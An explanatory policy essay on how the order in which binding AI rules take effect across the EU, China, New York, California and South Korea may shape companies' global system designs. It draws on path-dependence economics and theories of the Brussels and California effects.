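# How the Order in Which AI Rules Take Effect Shapes Global System Design

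## What it means for an AI rule to take effect

Since about 2021, a number of governments have moved from mostly offering advice on artificial intelligence to writing binding law. When the European Union chose binding rules in 2024, the legal scholar Smuha observed in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators were still issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. China, South Korea, New York City and the states of California and New York now have binding AI rules too, and the requirements take effect on different dates. The companies that must comply tend to sell much the same product everywhere. The first rule to take effect may settle how a company builds its system for the whole world, so that later rules, even stricter ones, apply to a finished design. Companies may instead build for the strictest rule whenever it takes effect, or build separately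 for each place.

A company might sell CV-sorting software to employers in both New York City and the EU. Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The EU classes the software as a high-risk AI system, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains, and will demand more of the company itself: automatic logs, detailed technical documentation and a formal declaration that the system conforms. Those duties start on 2 December 2027, almost four and a half years after New York City began enforcing its law.

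In 2023 the company could have added a bias test to its existing product and left everything else for later. It could have rebuilt the product once for the EU's longer list, although EU legislators were still negotiating it. Or it could have kept a separate New York version. The dispute is over which of these options companies tend to choose.

### The dates in a law

People who speak of a law "taking effect" can mean any of several dates, and the EU's AI Act has all of them.

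Legislators pass a law before it takes effect. The EU signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024 and published it in the Official Journal of the EU on 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August, the twentieth day after publication. This made it part of EU law and started the countdown to its deadlines, but no AI company had to do anything that day.

Companies plan around the application date, when duties start to bind. The AI Act has several. Its bans on practices such as social scoring, and a duty to train staff, have applied since 2 February 2025. Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products) followed on 2 August 2025. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, when further rules began to apply, including transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content.

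Fines can start even later. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide for businesses, treats "applicable" in EU law as meaning that a regulator can enforce the duty. That works as a rule of thumb, but the AI Act departs from it twice. One departure concerns providers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission can fine up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. These providers' duties began in August 2025, but the list of dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that Article 101 did not apply until a year later. Data Protection Report presents that year as a grace period for companies that signed the Commission's code of practice, but the Commission could not fine providers that hadn't signed either.

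The bans took even longer to become enforceable. They bound companies from February 2025, the chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, and national authorities began enforcing the bans only in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. At that point, most member states were still behind schedule in setting up those authorities.

A rule may take effect later, or not at all, for products already on the market. Under Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model released on 1 August 2025 therefore got two more years than one released the next day. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026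 to start marking their output. Among high-risk systems already on the market, those for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, while others stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

An application date backed by penalties is a binding deadline, unlike a voluntary commitment such as the AI Pact, in which the Commission invites companies to follow the Act's main duties before they apply.

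### What a deadline can fix

A deadline can shape later AI products only if it affects design choices that are hard to change afterwards. These choices make up a product's system architecture, though engineers often use "architecture" more narrowly to mean the layout of a program or a neural network.

The clearest example is the AI Act's logging rule, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems that identify people at a distance by their bodies or faces, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the minimum the logs must include: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. Adding these logs to a live product means changing what it stores and where.

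Generative systems must mark their output so that software can detect it as AI-made. Data Protection Report advises that most businesses with a chatbot under their own brand will need the supplier of the underlying model to do this for them. The supplier's choice of marking method then carries over into every product its customers build.

Training data is harder to change later than either. Providers must develop high-risk systems on data sets that meet specified quality criteria, and a company that discovers after training that its data falls short may have to retrain the system.

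A system's built-in limits count as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Besides purpose-built "nudifier" apps, the ban also covers any system whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or user-facing functions make such images a foreseeable result, if the provider has no adequate safeguards. The legislators' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

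Whether to vary the product by region is also an architectural choice, and possibly the most important one here. Once a company has built a switch to turn a feature off in one country, it can use the same switch when the next country's rule takes effect, which is much less work than starting without one.

Many legal duties require only small changes to a product. For example, a company can tell users that they are talking to a chatbot by adding a line of text. The EU's high-risk duties affect a system's design more deeply because they apply during development, and Data Protection Report expects them to be harder to retrofit after launch.

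### How a rule travels

Rules also have effects outside the place that made them. In de facto spread, companies follow one place's rule in other places that do not require it, for instance by marking AI images for users in Brazil because European law requires the mark in Europe. In de jure spread, another government writes a similar rule into its own law. The evidence for the first is in products, and for the second in statutes and what their drafters had read. South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's "high-risk", and the National Assembly passed it six months after the EU signed its own law. Borrowing is plausible, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove it.

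Observers can see a rule spread de facto to another jurisdiction only before a similar rule applies there. China's detailed rules on labelling AI content have applied since 1 September 2025, and the EU's marking duty since 2 August 2026. A company that marked its images in Europe in January 2026 had no European duty to do so. It might have been following the Chinese rules there too, or preparing early for the EU date, and an outside observer could not tell which. Once the European duty applied, a mark on a European image was evidence only of compliance with that duty.

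### The calendar

The table below lists the main binding AI rules in order of application date.

| Rule | Passed, signed or issued | Application date | Penalties available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China: recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Same day |
| New York City: hiring tools (Local Law 144) | 10 November 2021 | 1 January 2023 | City enforcement from 5 July 2023 |
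| China: synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Same day |
| China: generative AI services | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Same day |
| EU AI Act: first eight bans | 13 June 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 in law; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| China: labels on AI content | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Same day |
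| California: SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Same day |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | After a grace period of at least a year |
| EU AI Act: transparency | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Same day |
| EU AI Act: ban on "nudifier" and child-abuse imagery systems | 8 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Same day |
| New York State: RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Same day |
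| EU AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | Same day |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | Same day |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover developers of the most capable models. A broader definition of an AI rule would add earlier entries to the list, such as Illinois's requirement, in effect since January 2020, that employers tell applicants about AI analysis of their video interviews.

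### Why the EU moved its own dates

In 2026, EU legislators changed the dates in the last two rows through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, nicknamed the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, by sixteen months, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, by twelve months.

Sources disagree about when the EU adopted its simplified AI rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council of member states' governments decided on 29 June, and the two presidents signed on 8 July. The European Parliament's own record of the text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), confirms 16 June,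 and EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The May date looks like a mistake for 29 June. The rules were published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

In recital 40 of the regulation, the legislators explained that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the official guidance and the national authorities. They argued that keeping the August 2026 date risked raising compliance costs by more than the date could justify. Companies and member states had been complaining about the pace for some time, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

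The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 tied the start of the high-risk rules to the day when standards or other support tools were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council dropped that link and kept the two dates. Under the Commission's plan, companies designing systems could not have known the start date in advance.

For the eight months between the proposal to delay the rules and its publication, the legal date for a hiring tool was August 2026, but the likely date was December 2027. Companies with long development cycles had to choose which date to design for. Those that planned for August 2026 had presumably made many of their design choices by July 2026, when the delay became law, and could not recover the money they had spent on them. An application date can therefore shape designs even if it is postponed before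 it arrives, so long as engineers believed in it when they made their choices.

The delay also changed the order of rules across borders. The EU's high-risk rules for hiring were originally due to apply five months before New York State's RAISE Act. They are now due to apply eleven months after it, and a year after a ban that was not in the original AI Act.

### First by which count?

The Commission describes the AI Act as the "first-ever comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide". That is fair if "first" refers to the date of passing and the emphasis is on "comprehensive". South Korea passed its own broad law later but put nearly all of it into application on 22 January 2026, while the EU's will not apply in full until August 2028. The EU is ahead on penalties, because fines for banned practices have been legally available there since August 2025, while the South Korean government promised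 to hold off on fines for at least a year.

Narrower rules came sooner, and they were also adopted in one order and applied in another. New York City's council voted for its hiring law seven weeks before Chinese regulators issued their rules on recommendation algorithms, but the Chinese rules applied ten months before the New York law and sixteen months before the city began to enforce it.

The choice of date matters most for the most capable models. The EU signed its rules for general-purpose models fifteen months before California's governor signed SB 53, and the EU's rules applied five months before California's. But California could seek penalties from 1 January 2026, while the Commission could not fine a model provider until 2 August 2026. The EU's rules therefore came first for a developer that responds to legal duties, but California's came first, by seven months, for one that responds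 only to the threat of a fine.

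## The view that the first binding deadline sets the design

When national governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the Council of the EU said it was the first law of its kind and "can set a global standard for AI regulation". European politicians had long hoped for this. In June 2019 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, told the G20 summit in Japan that the next European Commission should deliver AI rules similar to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that other countries were already imitating. By 2022 some EU lawmakers were arguing that the EU should pass the AI Act quickly to gain worldwide influence, according to the policy researcher Alex Engler in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Engler thought they were overrating the benefit.

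Those lawmakers wanted to be the first to pass a law. But a vote alone gives a company little reason to rebuild a product, so the stronger version of the claim is that the first binding deadline, not the first vote, determines system architecture worldwide.

### The regulatory first-mover advantage

Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, gives the clearest account of why governments might race to regulate AI. She borrows the idea of a first-mover advantage from business strategy, where it means the edge a company gains by launching a product or securing a resource before its rivals.

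If country A passes requirements for AI systems, its own companies must learn to meet them. Companies in country B that sell in A must meet them too, which adds a cost that B's purely domestic companies don't have. To remove that disadvantage, the exporters lobby B's government to adopt similar requirements. B copies A's rule, and its domestic companies start learning what A's companies have already paid to learn.

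Engler gives another reason for the same lobbying. A multinational that has standardised its product on one country's rule will oppose any later law that conflicts with that rule, to avoid building a second version. His example is LinkedIn, whose systems for placing job adverts and finding candidates run on data from its whole network, so engineers would struggle to separate a European model from the rest. He expected LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft, to resist laws elsewhere that clashed with the AI Act.

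Smuha adds in a footnote that country A must have a large consumer market open to foreign trade. This is a big concession, since it brings her argument close to the Brussels effect, in which the EU's rules spread because of its market size and strictness. It also means a small country can't expect much from being first.

### Keyboards and coin tosses

Smuha's mechanism explains how a rule gets into other countries' laws, but not why a product would keep its original design after a second, different rule arrives. The best support for that claim comes from economists who study path dependence, meaning processes whose outcome depends on the order of early events. They were writing about technologies, so applying their work to AI rules is an analogy.

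The famous example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his machine around 1870 to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were selling typewriters that did not jam and had more sensible layouts. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

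David names three conditions that produced this result. Keyboards and typing skills were useful only together ("technical interrelatedness"). The system became cheaper per user as more people joined it (economies of scale). Nobody could easily recover the time spent learning one layout ("quasi-irreversibility").

Compliance plausibly meets all three conditions. Logging software is worth more if auditors know how to read its logs, an audit method gets cheaper as more clients use it, and staff who have learned one procedure are expensive to retrain. If the analogy holds, the trained staff and the paperwork may be harder to change than the code.

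In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur built a mathematical model of such a process, later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Under increasing returns, each adopter makes the chosen technology more valuable to the next adopter.

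In an invented example, companies can log an AI system's decisions using method A or method B. Half the companies get 5 points more value from A because it suits their existing software, and the other half get 5 points more from B. Each company already using a method makes that method worth 2 points more to newcomers, since tools and experienced staff become easier to find.

When A is two companies ahead, a newcomer that prefers B would gain 4 points by joining the majority but lose 5 by giving up B, so it picks B. When A is three ahead, the newcomer would gain 6 and lose 5, so it picks A. Every later company also picks A, so A's lead can only grow.

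Until one method leads by three, the lead moves up or down by one with equal chance, like a running score of coin tosses. If A starts with a lead of *x*, its chance of winning is (*x* + 3)/6:

| Companies that adopt A before the others choose | A's chance of taking the whole market |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 2 in 3 |
| 2 | 5 in 6 |
| 3 | Certain |

An early rule that pushes just two companies to A therefore nearly settles the outcome. The subsidy needed to bring the next B-leaning company back to B also grows with delay, from just over 1 point when A leads by three to just over 15 when it leads by ten. Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the outset, because later nudges achieve nothing. He also shows that the market can settle on the worse technology, for instance if B would have improved faster than A with the same number of users.

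Real companies look ahead, unlike the adopters in Arthur's model. Both economists point out that this could strengthen lock-in, since people may choose a system just because they expect it to win. But it could also weaken the case that the first deadline sets the design. The AI Act's dates were public years in advance, and a company that knows a stricter rule is coming can design for it from the start.

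### From a deadline to a worldwide design

For example, holders of this view would expect the steps below at the CV-sorting company that faced New York City's bias-audit law in July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its high-risk duties.

A binding deadline affects the budget first. A manager can get money for an auditor and a compliance hire more easily by pointing to a fine on a known date than by pointing to a draft law abroad. The people hired learn the New York rule, and the company keeps the working habits they form.

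The team then freezes the design, meaning it stops accepting changes so that it can test and ship on time. By then, the product must include whatever the audit needs, such as records of how candidates from different groups scored. The team leaves features for a law still in draft to a later version. When the EU duty to keep logs arrives, engineers extend the records they already have.

Whether developers would ship the same design everywhere depends on the duty. Engler expected them to reuse logging worldwide, because it is useful to them anyway and easy to apply once built. He doubted that they would do the same with careful data cleaning, model testing or human oversight, which take effort for every system. On his account, a first rule would spread only its easily reused parts abroad.

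Suppliers can spread the rule's requirements to companies it doesn't cover. Audit firms and software vendors build for the earliest deadline because that is where the first paying customers are. Lawyers for the employers write clauses requiring the vendor to supply test results, and those clauses then appear in templates for clients in other states and countries. Each customer makes the tool cheaper for the next, as in Arthur's model.

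In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli examine the private bodies that write international technical standards, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In both, each country has one member body to speak for its industry. Drawing partly on surveys of American and European companies, Büthe and Mattli argue that companies do well if they hear of a proposal early and their country arrives with an agreed position, and that money and technical skill do not guarantee influence. European countries typically have one national standards body that passes on news and settles differences at home. The United States has many competing standards organisations, and its companies more often found out when a draft was nearly final. Companies that found out late then paid to switch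 to somebody else's specification.

An early deadline could give a country's industry this kind of head start, since companies that already have to comply can propose a design they have worked out. Governments have noticed the opportunity. Smuha reports that China and the United States fought over the leadership of the joint AI subcommittee when ISO and IEC set it up.

The EU's own record shows that this link does not always hold. The EU passed the AI Act long before the supporting standards were ready, and it later postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. Foreign companies also had a say in those standards because, as Engler notes, the European standards bodies work closely with the international ones.

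Finally, other lawmakers under time pressure may borrow definitions and categories from an existing statute, and the companies lobbying them will often prefer the wording they know. When the second rule takes effect, a product built for the first then already satisfies much of it.

### Predictions and ways to be wrong

If the first binding deadline sets the design, we would expect companies to make their costly changes shortly before that date and ship them even in places with no such rule. When a stricter rule took effect later, they would add to the product without changing its core. Later laws and standards would reuse the first rule's categories, even where their drafters had reasons to choose others. If the same rules had taken effect in the opposite order, companies would have ended up with a different product.

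Several findings would count against the view:

- Companies comply with the first rule only where it applies and sell a different version elsewhere.
- Companies leave the first deadline to a cheap patch, then redesign for a stricter rule that comes later.
- Companies remove the feature once the first rule lapses, which would mean that the threat of a fine was holding it in place and no lock-in had occurred.

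The EU is a difficult test case because it is often early, strict and large at once, and any of the three could explain why a company follows an EU rule worldwide. Cases in which a lenient rule applied before a strict one, or a small place acted before a large one, are more informative. New York City's hiring law is an example of a small place acting first. If it had no effect on products elsewhere, that would refute the bold claim about first deadlines but not Smuha's version, which requires a large market.

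### The argument that costly lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the keyboard story, and much of the theory built on it, since 1990. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they separate three things that people call path dependence. Some early choices persist harmlessly, like the side on which a person parts their hair. Others turn out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third kind, people could have known of a better option and would have gained from switching even after paying the cost, but did not switch.

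Only that last kind, the avoidable error, counts as a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because anyone who spots such an error can profit by organising the switch. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they concluded that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets had no empirical support. A 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had a similar result. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case of market participants staying with an inferior product.

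Applied to AI rules, the argument is that a company will rebuild its system when doing so is profitable. If a design made for New York served the company badly in Europe, the company would drop it.

But the view about deadlines requires only that early designs persist, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that persistence is common. They give the example of a firm that keeps its old machinery because running it costs less than buying and running something new. A company makes the same comparison when it chooses between a retrofit and a rebuild. Their argument concerns whether early rules leave companies with wasteful designs, not whether early rules set designs at all.

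David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, complained that his critics had defined serious lock-in so narrowly that rational people could hardly ever fall into it. Their definition counts a mistake only when escape is worth the price and nobody escapes, so it leaves out the money people do spend on escaping. His example was the repair of old software before the year 2000, which people counted as productive investment although part of it was the deferred cost of an earlier choice.

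Liebowitz and Margolis also limit their finding to private markets. Outside those markets, they write, "less is known", and in law precedent makes path dependence the normal expectation. A manufacturer can profit from persuading typists to switch keyboards, but it is hard to see who would profit in the same way from persuading a legislature to drop a definition it had copied.

However, part of David's reply counts against the deadline view. He holds that an outside shock, such as a new regulatory regime, can end lock-in, and a later AI rule is such a shock. Arthur's result concerns small subsidies, whereas fines under the AI Act can run to a share of a company's worldwide turnover. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect an early design to survive later rules that are compatible with it or weakly enforced, but little reason to expect it to survive a heavily enforced rule that forbids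 it. For those cases, holders of the view have to argue that lobbying and copying will soften the later rule before it applies.

### The late-mover argument

Others think being first is a handicap. UKTN's *The UK has a late-mover advantage in AI regulation*, an opinion piece from June 2024, compared the EU to the hare and Britain to the tortoise, saying the EU was rushing into detailed rules for something it could not yet understand. The idea goes back at least to 1915, when the economist Thorstein Veblen, cited in David's keyboard paper, used Britain's undersized railway wagons to illustrate "the penalties of taking the lead".

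China's regulators issued rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, argues that ChatGPT's release made the rules obsolete almost at once, including the term "deep synthesis", which hardly anyone outside Chinese regulation uses. Within eight months, the regulators had issued new rules for generative AI.

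A government that waits can watch such things happen and copy only what works. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects AI regulation to develop in roughly this way, with governments monitoring one another's results and borrowing selectively. He finds the early signs of the AI Act's influence weaker than EU policymakers had hoped. The declaration from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 included many of the Act's concerns but did not cite it as a source, and the United States and Britain did not sign.

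Supporters of the first-deadline view can accept most of this. A jurisdiction that regulates later may well write the better law, but companies keep building while it learns, so its better rule arrives after the products already exist. Waiting also helps only if someone else is trying an alternative. Smuha makes this point against early convergence in general. If every country adopts the same mistaken approach, the mistake is worldwide and there is no competing model with better results to learn from.

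China's example is also weaker evidence against this view than it appears. The 2023 rules replaced the vocabulary, but Article 12 requires providers to label generated images and video according to the 2022 rules. A company that had built its labelling for the January 2023 deadline could keep it.

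## The view that the strictest rule in a large market sets the design

A company that expects a stricter rule has little reason to design its product around a weaker one that takes effect sooner. On this view, the strictest rule in a market too big to give up determines the design, and the order in which rules take effect only affects when companies do the work. By this reasoning, New York City's bias-audit law mattered little to the makers of CV-sorting software, because the EU, a far larger market, was about to impose stricter requirements.

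People often treat two different arguments for this view as one. David Vogel's is about lobbying and changes in the law, while Anu Bradford's is about the cost of making two versions of a product.

### Vogel's California effect

California limited car exhaust before the US federal government did, and federal law has let it keep stricter limits than other states since 1967. Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, named the California effect after the state in *Trading Up* (1995), where he argued against the belief that open trade causes a "race to the bottom", in which governments loosen their rules to help local industry. Vogel and Kagan's *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002) describes the effect as a race towards stringency.

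Exporters lobby for the rule they already meet, as in Smuha's account, but here the strictest rule spreads rather than the earliest. A carmaker that has paid to build cleaner cars for a strict market wants the same rule at home, where rivals that don't export can still sell cheaper, dirtier ones. Vogel's example was the German car industry, which already built cars to American emissions limits and in the 1980s supported tighter limits in the European Community.

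Vogel's California effect describes how laws change. It does not depend on carmakers choosing to sell the clean version everywhere. In the case that gave the effect its name, American manufacturers sold "California cars" alongside "49-state cars" for years.

Studies of the effect have given mixed results. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that countries exporting cars to stricter markets tend to have stricter emission rules at home, as Vogel would expect. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied US states' spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. Even its immediate neighbours did not seem to follow it.

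The two findings are compatible. Most spending on pollution control goes to factories, and California's rules apply to cars sold in Los Angeles but not to factories in Nevada. A strict rule can influence products made elsewhere if they cross the border, and AI software crosses borders more easily than cars do.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia, introduced the Brussels effect in a 2012 paper and expanded it into a book in 2020. She argues that a company selling in the EU will often apply the EU's rule everywhere because one version is cheaper than two. This doesn't require other governments to act. Companies may later lobby those governments for matching laws, but this seems to be rare for EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, knew of only one EU scheme that had demonstrably spread through such lobbying,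 a programme for environmental management.

Bradford's effect requires five conditions to hold together.

The market must be large enough that leaving costs more than complying. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more. Some developers still stay away, at least for a while. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that 11% of 375 language models reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% for the UK. The researchers attributed most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

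The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from model developers and ask for access to their models. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), the office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct at the end of that month. If companies expect this lack of enforcement to continue, they can ignore the rules inside the EU, and the rules would then have no effect on the products they sell elsewhere.

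The third condition is that the rules be strict, because a rule that requires no more than other countries already do changes nothing abroad. The EU's duties on hiring tools are stricter than most countries' rules. Its rules on recommendation algorithms may not meet this condition, because China regulated those algorithms sooner and in some respects more strictly.

The rule must also have an inelastic target, one that can't move out of reach. Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay put, with capital, which can move. A job applicant in Lyon stays there wherever the software company is based, and the AI Act covers foreign providers whose systems produce output used in the EU. If the Act had covered only companies that train models in Europe, developers could have escaped it by renting computers elsewhere.

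The last condition is non-divisibility, meaning that the company can't cheaply split its conduct by region. Mergers are the clearest case, because two global companies can't merge everywhere except Europe. In AI, a model's training data is hard to divide, since a version trained on different data is a different model. A notice that users are talking to a chatbot is easy to divide, because the company can show it only to visitors from the EU.

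### The 2022 forecast for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung applied an expanded form of these conditions to the Commission's 2021 proposal. In their account, a company first decides whether Europe is still worth serving under the new rule. If it is, the company then decides what to sell everywhere else. The cost of developing a compliant version doesn't affect this second decision, because the company will pay it anyway to serve Europe.

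A company that sells the compliant version abroad may spend more per customer and lose some customers who dislike that version or its price. If it sells a separate version there instead, it has to duplicate development and paperwork. The company picks whichever option is more profitable.

Duplication is most expensive when compliance requires what they call "early forking", a change to a fundamental part of the system early in its development. If the EU required a change in how a company trains its base model, the company would need a second base model to keep its original design elsewhere, and it would have to do all later improvement, testing and product development twice. If compliance needed only a filter on the finished model's output, the company could switch the filter off outside Europe and avoid nearly all of this duplication.

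Their forecast for de facto spread varied by type of system:

| Part of the 2021 proposal | Expected de facto spread | What it depended on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely | Whether the duties went beyond existing rules |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Whether buyers value EU compliance; how regional the industry is |
| Remote biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps | Whether EU rules become a mark of trust |
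| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Whether compliance requires early forking; how large the high-risk market grows |
| Credit scoring, education, infrastructure, policing | Unlikely | Buyers are mostly regional or governments |
| Notices for chatbots and AI content | Weak, or likely for some | Whether users see notices as a sign of quality |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition | Unlikely | They mainly bind governments |

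Among the high-risk duties, Siegmann and Anderljung thought risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity most likely to spread. Their list leaves out data quality and human oversight, and Engler doubted that those two would spread. He was more confident about chatbots, and his Brookings article predicted disclosure on most websites and apps worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung wavered between a very weak effect and a likely one for some systems.

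They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, but few have so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* counted Peru as an imitator and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Almada, in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, thinks the Act will have less influence than the GDPR because governments have more alternative templates to choose from. The argument about production costs would still hold, since a company can build to the EU's rule even if no other government copies it.

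The forecast gave different reasons for doubting that American or Chinese rules would set the global design. It considered the United States unlikely to write stricter AI rules than the EU, and only stricter rules could have this effect. China might well be stricter, but its dominant technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and those that did, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, already ran separate products. Western companies often had special versions for China too. Since these companies had already paid for separate versions, a strict Chinese rule gave them no reason to change what they sold elsewhere. The forecast did allow that Chinese exports might carry Chinese rules with them, and that governments with similar aims might copy China's laws.

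### Drezner on bargaining power

The political scientist Daniel Drezner agrees that large markets matter but emphasises the role of governments rather than production managers. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argued that the great economic powers, chiefly the United States and the EU, make the rules of the world economy. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala found this argument mostly persuasive in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007).

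Drezner argues that the outcome depends on who agrees with whom. When the two big powers agree, smaller countries adjust, because losing access to both markets would cost them too much. When the powers disagree, they usually set rival standards and recruit followers. Some agreements are "sham standards", so loose that they have no real effect.

This makes a single worldwide AI design look unlikely. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes US federal regulation as close to non-existent, and the White House has presented AI regulation as a threat to American leadership. An American company may therefore have its government's support in resisting an EU rule. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, notes that after the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, some US firms sued and others redesigned only their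 European services.

Bradford would reply that a company still has to choose what to build, whatever governments think of each other. That argument holds when a feature is expensive to build in separate regional versions, but it is weaker when the company can limit the feature to Europe with a setting. Political pressure at home gives the company another reason to do so.

### Why the order of dates would matter little

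Dates play no role in Drezner's account, which depends only on who has power and what they want, and a small role in Bradford's. Suppose our CV-sorting company is certain that it will stay in Europe and that the EU's duties will apply during the life of its product. It will have to pay for logs and technical documentation sooner or later, and building them in from the start avoids a rebuild. The New York audit is then a small addition. If the EU's rule had applied in 2023 and New York's in 2027, the finished product would have looked much the same, whereas under the first-deadline view it would have looked different.

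Companies building to the stricter rule before it applies would be evidence for this view. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) says that companies in supply chains linked to the EU often do this to avoid costly changes later, but its data do not record when companies changed their designs.

Bradford's argument depends heavily on the strictest rule being certain. The Commission's 2021 proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which several large developers called impossible in some cases. In early 2022 the French presidency of the Council proposed adding "to the best extent possible". A company that had designed for the strict 2021 wording would have been aiming at a standard that never became law. For hiring tools designed in early 2023, the first binding deadline probably influenced developers more than Bradford's argument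 allows, because New York's law was in final form while the EU's was still a draft.

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought order mattered, mostly for how laws spread. They saw the EU's head start as one reason other governments might copy its rules, and they thought China was less likely to do so in areas where it had already written its own.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, working with UNESCO, compiled the largest dataset on whether the Act is already shaping companies abroad. They had a language model read the public documents of 2,972 companies, such as annual reports and policy pages, and record a practice only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample.

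Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% named the AI Act, 12% the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and 10% the international ISO/IEC standards. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a further analysis by the foundation, which found that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU and that 35% of those are American.

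These percentages sit on top of one another, so the absolute numbers are small. Thirteen percent of 2,972 is about 386 companies, of which roughly 205 cite the Act. About 96 of them are outside the EU, and about 34 are American. "Nearly half" of the citing companies is therefore around 3% of the sample. (One page of the foundation's report gives 28.7% instead of 13% for companies following a framework, but its sector figures fit 13% much better.)

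Hajdari's article opens by saying that these non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later says that the Act binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this legal reach from other ways EU standards spread. An American company that cites the Act may only be obeying it in Europe. Showing de facto spread would require evidence that the company also changed what it sells in the United States.

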